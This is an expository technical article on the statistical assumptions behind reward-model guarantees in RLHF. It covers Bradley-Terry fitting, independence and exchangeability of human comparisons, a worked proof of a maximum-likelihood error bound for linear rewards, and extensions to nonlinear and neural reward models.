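# Independent, identically distributed comparisons in the guarantees for reward models

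## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the meaning of independence

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each response an AI system might make to a prompt. Developers fit it to human comparisons. For each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer, and fitting adjusts the model until the preferred responses tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, so errors in the reward model can carry over into the assistant's behaviour.

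Theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, a reward model approaches the true scores as comparisons accumulate, or predicts new comparisons about as well as old ones. The conditions usually include that the comparisons are independent, and often that they all come from a single unchanging source. Real data collection fits these conditions poorly, because a few dozen people may supply all the labels, with several judgements on each prompt, while the models that write the responses keep changing. How much this matters depends on which of several kinds of independence a given theorem assumes.

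### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models' answers. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

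That gives a prompt, two responses and a label. But some particular person chose the label on some particular day, and here the day matters: until February 2018, when Zuma left office, a well-informed rater would have had good reason to choose the other answer. A full comparison record therefore has six entries,

$$(x,\; A,\; B,\; z,\; k,\; t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the responses, $z$ is the label (1 if the rater preferred $A$, 0 if $B$), $k$ identifies the rater and $t$ is the date. The first three entries together make up the query, which is what the rater has in view before giving any label.

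The usual training loss does not include $k$ or $t$. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and stored each judgement as a triple of two clips and a label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors produced its training data, and the loss is computed over a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so it treats all the contractors' judgements alike. OpenAI evidently knew who had labelled what, since the team also split the labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training, but the loss did not use this information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives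 the same three-part record as the usual form of a preference dataset, a few lines before noting that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

Dropping the rater and date fields is harmless if neither affects the label. Otherwise, comparisons with the same rater or from the same week share a cause that the loss does not include.

### The Bradley-Terry model and maximum likelihood

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The preference probability, meaning the chance that a rater picks $A$ over $B$, is then

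$$P(z=1 \mid x,A,B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so comparisons can determine the "true scores" only up to a shift. Neither $k$ nor $t$ appears on the right-hand side, so the formula assigns a query the same preference probability regardless of who answers it or when.

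With $n$ comparisons in hand, and $d_i=r(x_i,A_i)-r(x_i,B_i)$ for the score difference on the $i$-th query, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward model is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[z_i\log\sigma(d_i)+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(d_i)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate with the largest product of the probabilities it assigns to the labels the raters actually gave. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to handle and has its maximum in the same place. Suppose raters give three labels on one query, two for $A$ and one for $B$. If $p$ is the preference probability for $A$, the product is $p^2(1-p)$. This equals 0.125 at $p=0.5$ and 0.081 at $p=0.9$, and it peaks at $p=2/3$, the observed share. The fitted score difference is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

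Multiplying the labels' separate probabilities gives their joint probability only if the labels are independent given the queries. One can still maximize the same sum when the labels are dependent, and the result may be a good estimate. But it is no longer strictly the maximum-likelihood estimate, and any claim about its accuracy needs a separate argument.

### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

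Random quantities are independent if knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the rest. They are identically distributed if each has the same probability distribution. Comparisons are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when both hold, so that each comparison is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. That distribution consists of the comparison distribution, which determines how often each query appears, and the preference probability, which determines how likely each label is for a given query.

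Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. and requires only that shuffling a sequence leave its joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but many exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. *Predictive PAC learnability* (Pestov, 2010) gives the most extreme example, a single random value repeated forever. This sequence is exchangeable because shuffling identical copies changes nothing, but its values are not independent because the first determines all the others.

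A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti describes everything that lies between these extremes. Informally, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as i.i.d. draws from a distribution that is itself random. For labels that take only the values 0 and 1, *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) puts it in terms of a coin: first pick the coin's weight at random, then flip that one coin again and again. As a formula, the probability of a particular run of $n$ labels with $m$ ones in it is

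$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int_0^1 p^{m}(1-p)^{n-m}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the weight $p$. The order of the labels drops out and only the count remains.

The sequence must be infinite, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) stresses. Suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds one red and one blue. Red-then-blue is as likely as blue-then-red, so the pair is exchangeable. But the second ball is always the opposite color from the first, and picking a coin at random and flipping it twice cannot guarantee opposite results. The requirement is fairly mild for preference data, because the labels collected only need to be a possible start of a sequence that continues indefinitely under the same rules.

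Now apply this to raters. Take one query, and suppose that half of all raters prefer $A$ with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Over the whole population the preference probability is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6$. Pick one rater at random and let that person judge the query over and over, with no memory of earlier answers. (Nobody would collect data in quite this way, but a long list of different queries that all divide raters along the same line would do as well.)

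Each label favours $A$ with probability 0.6, so the labels are identically distributed. They are also exchangeable, since $A$ then $B$ has probability $0.5\times0.09+0.5\times0.21=0.15$, the same as $B$ then $A$. But they are not independent, because two labels for $A$ in a row have probability $0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.09=0.45$, whereas independence would give 0.36. One label for $A$ is evidence that the rater belongs to the first group, so it raises the probability of a second from 0.6 to 0.75.

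As the batch grows, the share of labels for $A$ converges to 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the rater, rather than to the population share of 0.6. The fitted score difference converges to 2.20 or −0.85, whereas the population share corresponds to 0.41. So with probability one half, the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the population, and more labels from the same rater will not correct this. A textbook confidence interval would not reveal the error, because it would shrink around 0.9 or 0.3. Differences between raters cause this error because a single randomly drawn rater provides all the labels. If a new rater were drawn for each label, the labels would be i.i.d. and their average would converge to 0.6.

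### Consistency and generalization bounds

Whether 0.9 is a mistake in that example depends on what the reward model is for. It is a very poor estimate of the population's preference, but close to the best possible prediction of what this rater will say next. The theorems differ in a similar way.

An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow, so a claim of consistency assumes that a true value exists. Consistency results often include a rate of convergence. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the distance between estimated and true parameters when scores are linear in known features, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) establishes a convergence rate for neural networks.

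A generalization bound limits, with high probability, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new draws. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the error on new draws as the error on the underlying population, so the theorem requires a population that supplies both the training data and the new draws. *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) states that Vladimir Vapnik's classical bounds assume independent and identically sampled examples whose joint distribution does not change over time. That distribution can take any form and need not come from a true reward.

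So a generalization bound can hold where consistency has no meaning. Fang and colleagues point to cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose raters prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each with probability 0.8, and all three pairs turn up equally often. The Bradley-Terry family is then misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true preference probabilities. By symmetry, its best fit scores all three alike and predicts 0.5 every time. Its average log-loss is about 0.69 on both a large training set and new comparisons, against 0.50 for the true probabilities. The gap between training error and error on new comparisons is nearly zero, as a generalization bound guarantees, even though the model has learned nothing about what people prefer.

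Pestov examines how much of the second kind of guarantee holds when the data are merely exchangeable. In his setting, a fixed unknown function labels the inputs without noise, and the task is to recover that function. The ordinary guarantee fails. In the sequence of identical copies, for example, a learner sees one input a million times and learns nothing about the function anywhere else. But with a somewhat larger sample, a guarantee still holds for future points of the same sequence. The theorem concerns exchangeable inputs rather than noisy labels, so it does not strictly cover the rater example, but the same lesson applies there. Exchangeable data support predictions about further data that share whatever random choice, such as the choice of rater, was made before the first observation.

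### Independent labels and independent queries

People often run together two separate claims under the heading of i.i.d. comparisons. One is that the labels are independent given the queries. Writing $q_i=(x_i,A_i,B_i)$ for the $i$-th query,

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(z_i\mid q_i).$$

The other is that the queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are themselves independent draws from one source. Either can hold without the other.

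Suppose a company writes a fixed list of a thousand queries, all about cooking, and gives each to a different randomly chosen rater. The labels are independent given the queries, but the queries are not a random sample from any population. We can still learn a good deal from the data about scores on those queries, and on others if the reward model has the right form, but no sampling argument extends the result to questions about tax law. Now suppose the company instead draws its queries independently from a large pool of user traffic and gives them all to one randomly chosen rater. The queries are i.i.d., but the labels are dependent, for the reason given in the 0.9 and 0.3 example. If the analysis also holds the rater fixed, that dependence disappears, but the results describe only that rater. Whether the labels are dependent is always relative to what the analysis conditions on, which is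 why the missing field $k$ matters.

Zhu and colleagues assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution, that responses come from a distribution that depends on the prompt, and that each label is a coin flip with the Bradley-Terry probability. Yet they state their bound on the parameters conditional on the queries in the dataset, and measure the error in directions that those queries cover, so that bound relies on the assumption about the labels. To assess how well a language model would do if it followed the learned scores, they average over prompts from the fixed distribution, so that result also depends on where the prompts come from. Fang and colleagues observe that the usual assumption in the wider Bradley-Terry literature, that outcomes are independent given which pairs were compared, implicitly assumes that the choice of pairs did not depend on how strong the items were.

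The second claim deserves as much suspicion as the first. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's test interface. Ouyang and colleagues allowed at most 200 prompts per user, removed prompts with long shared openings, and kept each user's prompts entirely in either the training or the test data. These precautions are sensible if one user's prompts are likely to resemble each other. They limit the dependence between prompts and keep it from inflating the test results, but they don't make one user's prompts independent.

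Exchangeability can hold for one field of the record and fail for another. Raters are exchangeable if swapping any two of them, along with all their labels, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. They may still differ, but nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. Prompts are exchangeable if the same is true when any two are swapped along with all their data, which fails if, for example, the coding questions all come first. Dates are exchangeable if any two collection days can be swapped in this way, which allows for good and bad days but not for a trend.

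The condition on dates can fail even with a single rater and a fixed set of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's labels shift with their state during annotation. If tired days fall at random, the days remain exchangeable, though labels from the same day are dependent. But if the rater grows steadily more tired during a project, early and late labels have different distributions, and shuffling them would hide a real change.

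## The maximum-likelihood bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound for linear reward models. They assume that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution and that labels are drawn independently from the Bradley-Terry model. Their short proof uses the independence of the labels but does not depend on where the prompts came from.

### The set-up

Suppose a fixed function $\phi$ turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

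$$r_\theta(x,A)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,A).$$

In a language model, $\phi$ would be the network without its last layer, so fitting the reward model means learning only the last layer's weights $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because in InstructGPT the features could also change during reward training.

No feature vector is longer than $L$, and the true weight vector $\theta^\star$ is no longer than $W$. The weights also sum to zero, a convention meant to leave only one candidate for the true weights. A query affects the likelihood only through the difference between its two feature vectors,

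$$u_i=\phi(x_i,A_i)-\phi(x_i,B_i),$$

because the score difference is $\theta^{\top}u_i$. Given the limits on length, this score difference always lies between $-2LW$ and $2LW$.

The prompts have a fixed distribution $\rho$, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with weights $\theta^\star$. $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate among all weight vectors that satisfy the length limit and have entries that sum to zero.

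### The bound

The lemma holds for any $\lambda>0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda W^2},$$

where

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^{\top},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LW}+e^{-2LW}},$$

and $C$ is a universal constant that the paper leaves unspecified. (The printed lemma has $LW$ in the exponents. Its proof needs $2LW$, which the paper's later theorems also use.)

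The norm on the left looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Write $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^\star$ for the error in the weights. With $\lambda=0$,

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta^{\top}u_i)^2,$$

so the norm is the root-mean-square error in the fitted score differences, averaged over the queries in the data. The small number $\lambda$ is there because $\Sigma$ may have no inverse. If the queries vary in every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero.

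With 100 features, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 3 and the square root of $103/10{,}000$ is about 0.10. This figure excludes the constants $C$ and $1/\gamma$, which are not small.

### The proof

To keep the formulas short, let $\lambda=0$ and suppose that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. Let $\mathcal L(\theta)$ be the negative log-likelihood divided by $n$.

The proof starts with the curvature of this loss. Its matrix of second derivatives is

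$$\nabla^2\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(\theta^{\top}u_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^{\top}u_i)\big)\,u_iu_i^{\top}.$$

The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ equals $1/4$ when the two responses tie and shrinks as one pulls ahead. Over the allowed range it never falls below $\gamma$, so the loss curves upward at least as strongly as $\gamma\Sigma$. The labels do not appear in this expression, which means that the curvature depends only on the queries. A Taylor expansion around the true weights then gives

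$$\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\theta^\star)+g^{\top}\Delta+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2,\qquad g=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^\star).$$

Since $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss over a set that contains $\theta^\star$, $\mathcal L(\hat\theta)$ cannot exceed $\mathcal L(\theta^\star)$. Combining this with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

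Nothing so far involves probability. The error in the weights is at most a constant times the size of the gradient at the truth, and what remains is to show that this gradient is small. It is

$$g=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_iu_i,\qquad V_i=z_i-\sigma(\theta^{\star\top}u_i).$$

Each $V_i$ is the gap between a label and its probability. If the preference probability is $p$, then $V_i$ equals $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ with probability $1-p$, so it has mean zero given the query. The zero mean relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct, with the same $\theta^\star$ for every label.

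The squared size of the gradient is a double sum over pairs of labels,

$$\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n M_{ij}V_iV_j,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{1}{n^2}u_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u_j.$$

The weights of the $n$ terms with $i=j$ add up to $d/n$, and each $V_i$ has variance at most $1/4$, so these terms contribute at most $d/(4n)$ in expectation. This is where the $d/n$ in the bound comes from. The other $n^2-n$ terms have expectation zero if the labels are independent given the queries. If the labels are dependent, these cross terms can have nonzero expectations, and there are enough of them for their sum to far exceed the contribution of the first $n$ terms.

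A guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ needs more than an average. Zhu and colleagues use an inequality that Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang published in 2012, which applies if $\mathbb E\exp(\sum_i c_iV_i)\le\exp(\sum_i c_i^2/2)$ for every choice of constants $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Each $V_i$ satisfies the condition on its own, because it has mean zero and never exceeds 1 in size. To get from the separate labels to all of them at once, one writes

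$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\sum_i c_iV_i}\,\Big|\,q_1,\dots,q_n\Big]=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{c_iV_i}\,\big|\,q_i\big].$$

**This equality is the line that uses the independence of the labels given the queries.** In the paper it is easy to miss, since the authors simply define $V$ as a random vector "with independent components". The inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2\le\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

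and substituting this into the earlier inequality proves the lemma for $\lambda=0$. A positive $\lambda$ only adds the term $\lambda W^2$.

One can also pin down the constant. The written proof drops the factor $1/2$ from the Taylor expansion, which makes the result too strong by a factor of two. But it also lets each $V_i$ range from $-1$ to $1$, when its two possible values are only 1 apart, and this overstates the noise by a factor of two. The two cancel, leaving

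$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

so $C=\sqrt3$ is large enough when $\lambda=0$. In the example with 100 features and 10,000 labels, the square root is about 0.12. If score differences never exceed 2, then $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5 and the guaranteed error is 1.13, a poor guarantee for quantities that lie between $-2$ and $2$. Actual errors should be much smaller. When most pairs are close to a tie, standard large-sample theory puts the typical error near $2\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.2, which would move a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.55. The bound is therefore more useful for its rate (four times the labels, half the error) than for its numerical value.

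### Prompts, raters and dates in the proof

The proof does not require prompts to be sampled at random. The curvature depends on the feature differences but not on where they came from, and the calculation with $V$ holds the queries fixed. A developer could write the prompts by hand, or use one prompt a thousand times, and the bound would still hold with $\Sigma$ computed from those queries.

Holding the whole list of queries fixed rules out data collection in which earlier labels influence later queries. With such data, the later queries carry information about the earlier labels, so $V_i$ need not have mean zero given the full list. The proof then needs a martingale version of the concentration step.

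The set-up has no symbols for raters or dates, so its assumptions about them are implicit in $\theta^\star$ and $V$. The same weight vector must fit every label, regardless of who gave it or when, or the $V_i$ will not all have mean zero. A rater's habits also must not push several of the $V_i$ in the same direction. Choosing a new rater at random for each label would remove this dependence, but it might not preserve the Bradley-Terry form, because an average of different logistic curves is generally not logistic.

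The freedom to use any queries also depends on the linear model being correct. If no $\theta$ reproduces the preference probabilities, the fitted model can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on how often each query appears. The comparison distribution then affects the quantity being estimated, even if the labels are independent.

### Ten copies of every label

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records but only 1,000 separate judgements, each appearing ten times. The repetition multiplies the log-likelihood by ten, which does not move its maximum, so $\hat\theta$ is the same as the estimate from the 1,000 originals. The matrix $\Sigma$ is an average, so it does not change either. The error is therefore the same as before copying, and the correct figure is $\sqrt{103/1{,}000}$, or about 0.32. Using $n=10{,}000$ in the formula would give 0.10, which is too small by a factor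 of $\sqrt{10}$.

The proof fails at the product formula. Ten copies of one $V_i$ add up to $10V_i$, which has 100 times the variance of $V_i$, while the sum of ten independent terms would have only 10 times the variance. The variance is larger because the cross terms between copies no longer average to zero. No choice of $C$ makes the bound hold, because enough copies make its right-hand side arbitrarily small without changing the error.

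The effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision as the dependent ones, is 1,000 here. Copying invalidates only the claimed error rate, since $\hat\theta$ still converges to $\theta^\star$ as the number of separate judgements grows. Counting those judgements instead of the records corrects the rate.

The developer could instead repeat each query ten times and collect a new, independent label each time. There would again be 10,000 records and at most 1,000 distinct queries, but the $V_i$ would be independent given the queries, so the lemma would apply with $n=10{,}000$. Repeated queries can still leave some directions poorly tested, which $\Sigma$ reflects.

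### Directions never compared

If the reward has two features, length and accuracy, and every query in the dataset pairs responses of equal length, then the length entry of every $u_i$ is zero. An error in the weight on length changes none of the score differences in the data, so it adds nothing to $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$, and the bound holds however large the error is.

A positive $\lambda$ does not help. With it, the norm includes the error in the length weight, but the term $\lambda W^2$ on the right allows that error to be $CW$ or more. The limits on the lengths of $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^\star$ already keep the error below $2W$.

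This matters once developers train a language model on the scores, because training pushes the model toward any response with a high score. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four possible responses and true weights $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

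The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. All of the first group concern the second weight. Everything the data reveal about the first weight comes from the single comparison, and there the worse response, $a_2$, wins with probability 0.27. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate typically makes the first weight positive, and the top score goes to $a_1$ or $a_2$, each at least a full point worse than $a_4$. The expected loss from picking the top-scoring response is at least 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, since additional comparisons all go to the same pair. (The theorem covers every $n>1$, though the written proof only handles $n>500$.)

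This does not contradict the lemma, because an error of 2 in the first weight affects one query out of $n$ and so adds only $4/n$ to the squared norm. The estimate converges in the lemma's norm, but the policy (the rule that picks a response for each prompt) stays bad.

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues analyse is a pessimistic one. The lemma defines a region that contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. For each policy, one finds the lowest average score that any weights in this region would give it, and then picks the policy for which this lowest score is highest. In the example, a response that relies on the first weight pays a penalty that never shrinks, because only one comparison ever tested that weight. The penalty on $a_4$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so $a_4$ eventually wins. The general guarantee is

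$$\text{loss}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda W^2}\;\cdot\;\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))]-v\big)\Big\|,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and the loss is how far the chosen policy falls short of it in average true score. The last factor measures coverage: it is small if the data tested the directions in which the best policy's average features differ from a reference point $v$. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between scores, and the paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data. In the four-response example, with $v=0$, the coverage factor is close to 1.

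The prompt distribution $\rho$ now matters because the loss is an average over new prompts from $\rho$. But the training prompts don't have to come from $\rho$, since the pessimistic method takes $\rho$ as a known input and the coverage factor accounts for any mismatch with the training data. Drawing training prompts from $\rho$ is a natural way to get good coverage, but a well-chosen fixed list could also provide it. If the list contained only cooking questions, the factor would be very large for tax questions that rely on features that never varied in the cooking data.

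Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ across all problems whose coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$, so pessimism is optimal up to constants. They note that the method is hard to apply directly to a neural network. But InstructGPT's training included a penalty for moving far from the original language model, which they interpret as a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data.

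### Arbitrary comparison graphs

The factor $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest possible score difference. It is 9.5 when that difference is 2 and about 405 when it is 6. The factor is a worst case over the whole allowed range, so it is this large even if no query involves a pair with scores that far apart.

Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, remove this worst case in the classical setting, where each of $d$ items has its own free score. This is the linear model with one feature per item. They describe the data by a comparison graph, which has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone compared. The graph can have any shape, but they treat it as fixed. They assume that outcomes are independent given the graph, which is the same assumption about labels as in the lemma.

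Without a limit on the weights, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. If the comparison graph splits into separate pieces, no amount of data within the pieces can rank an item in one against an item in another. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt would form its own piece if every response had its own free score, but shared features connect the prompts.

A connected graph isn't enough either, because an item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. The exact requirement, which goes back to Zermelo and to Lester Ford in 1957, is that whenever the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. One can check this only after seeing the results. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that uses only the graph and the true scores. They weight each line in the graph by how informative its comparisons are, so pairs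 with similar scores count most. They then measure how well connected the weighted graph is by the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Fisher information matrix. If this eigenvalue is at least $2\log(d)/n$, the requirement fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$. This bound is weak for 100 items, at 0.2, but decent for 10,000, at 0.02.

Their error bound, which needs a somewhat stronger connectivity condition, replaces $\gamma$ with a quantity that depends only on the score gaps between compared items. Suppose the scores of $d$ items are spread evenly from $-b$ to $b$, and each item is compared only with those within $w$ places of it in the ranking. An earlier bound on the squared error by Nihar Shah and colleagues has a factor of $e^{4b}$, and the new one has $e^{4bw/d}$. With $b=3$ and $w$ equal to a tenth of the items, these factors are about 163,000 and 3.3. In simulations with 100 items,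 the new bound followed the growth of the actual error much more closely than the earlier one did.

Bong and Rinaldo point out that matching items of similar strength, as in this example, requires knowing roughly how strong they are. If that knowledge comes from earlier comparisons in the same dataset, the graph is no longer fixed in advance. They leave the theory of such designs to future work.

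### Rewards that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards by replacing the features with the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The resulting bound has an additional term proportional to how sharply the score curves as the weights change. This term does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound allows some error even with infinite data. They list removing the term as an open problem.

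*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes it under additional conditions. When the score is nonlinear, the second derivative of the loss includes an extra average of each label's noise $V_i$ times the curvature of the score. The earlier proof bounded this average by a constant. But at the true weights its terms have mean zero, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the paper bounds how much it can change between the true weights and the fitted ones. The estimation error then goes to zero at the usual rate.

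They assume i.i.d. samples, but their proof holds the queries fixed and treats only the labels as random, so it requires no more of the prompts than the linear lemma does. It uses the independence of the labels twice, once in the same product formula as before and once to show that the additional average shrinks.

Chen and colleagues also call their bound tighter in the linear case, arguing that the older one contains $\lambda W^2$ and so does not vanish for $\lambda>0$. This is true for a fixed $\lambda$. But Zhu and colleagues suggest letting $\lambda$ shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and then their bound vanishes at the same rate as the newer one, so Chen and colleagues' advance is in the nonlinear case.

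The conditions there are demanding. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, now computed from gradients at the true weights, must be positive, so the data must test every direction in the space of weights. Chen and colleagues show with a small example that pessimism cannot make up for a direction that no query tests: the best response owes its high score to a third feature that no other response has, no query includes that response, and the pessimistic policy never picks it. (Their example drops the rule that weights sum to zero, which would have fixed the third weight. With a fourth feature that no query tests either, the problem would return even under the rule.)

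A reward model with more weights than comparisons fails this condition, because $n$ gradient vectors cannot span more than $n$ directions. The length of the weight vector must also stay within a limit, which falls at least as fast as $1/d^2$ if the bounds on the score's derivatives stay fixed. The model in the paper's main experiment has 84 weights. Reward models built on large language models can have billions, far more than the number of comparisons available to train them, so the theorem gives no bound on the error in their weights.

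## Generalization bounds for neural reward models

When a reward model has more weights than there are comparisons, the data may still determine its predictions even though they cannot determine its weights. Sun and Shen therefore bound the error in the fitted preference probabilities on new queries. This error depends on the distribution that the new queries are drawn from, so the comparison distribution becomes part of the guarantee, although the linear proof did not need it.

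### Rater bias as independent noise

Sun and Shen begin with an account of how labels arise. Each response has a fixed true score $r(x,A)$. Rater $k$ perceives that score with a bias $b_k(x,A)$ and prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when

$$r(x,A)+b_k(x,A)\;>\;r(x,B)+b_k(x,B).$$

The same rater would always answer the same query the same way, so all the randomness comes from the biases. The third assumption is that the difference $b_k(x,A)-b_k(x,B)$ is an i.i.d. draw from the standard logistic distribution, for every prompt and every pair of responses. Such a draw falls below a given score difference $d$ with probability $\sigma(d)$, which yields the Bradley-Terry formula.

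The independence assumption matters much more than the logistic shape, since Gaussian differences give only a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstone model. If a rater has picked the longer response on fifty prompts in a row, independence implies that this is no evidence about the fifty-first, because the rater's bias there is a fresh draw. Sun and Shen also write the logistic distribution as conditional on the rater, which gives every rater the same preference probability on a given query. A thousand labels on different prompts from one person are then as informative as one label each from a thousand people, which is hard to believe if raters have settled tastes.

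Taken literally, the assumption cannot hold for all pairs at once. The difference in bias between $A$ and $C$ is the sum of the differences between $A$ and $B$ and between $B$ and $C$, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and Shen notice this and suggest giving each response an independent bias drawn from a Gumbel distribution, because the difference between two such biases is logistic. But one rater's judgements on overlapping pairs are then dependent. If three responses have equal true scores and a rater prefers $A$ to $B$, the same rater prefers $A$ to $C$ with probability 2/3, whereas independence would give 1/2.

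### The bound for neural networks

Bong and Rinaldo's setting gives every item a separate score. This works for a public leaderboard, for which Sun and Shen report 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. But raters typically see each response to a prompt only once, so $N$ responses yield only $N/2$ comparisons, and a reward model has to rely on shared features. Sun and Shen use a language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and fit a neural network that computes a score from the embedding.

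They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true preference probability is $p$ and the fitted one is $m$, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=p\log\frac pm+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m},$$

which is the extra log-loss that comes from predicting $m$ instead of $p$. For $p=0.5$ and $m=0.4$ it is about 0.02. Since it becomes infinite when $m$ reaches 0 or 1 and $p$ does not, the theorem caps each logarithm at a level $T$. Let $R_T$ be the average of this capped divergence over new queries. For large enough $n$,

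$$R_T\;\le\;C'\,T\,h\,\varphi_n\log^2 n,\qquad \varphi_n=K\,n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $h$ is the number of layers, $C'$ is an unspecified constant and $K$ is an explicit one that depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $d$. The smoothness $\beta$ is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the true score. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the queries pit a response against a far better one: the chance that a preference probability falls below $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. (If scores are bounded, $\alpha=1$ is always available, but the constant grows exponentially with the bound, much like $1/\gamma$ in the linear case.) The theorem also requires a sparse network of a suitable size, and training that gets close to the lowest possible loss.

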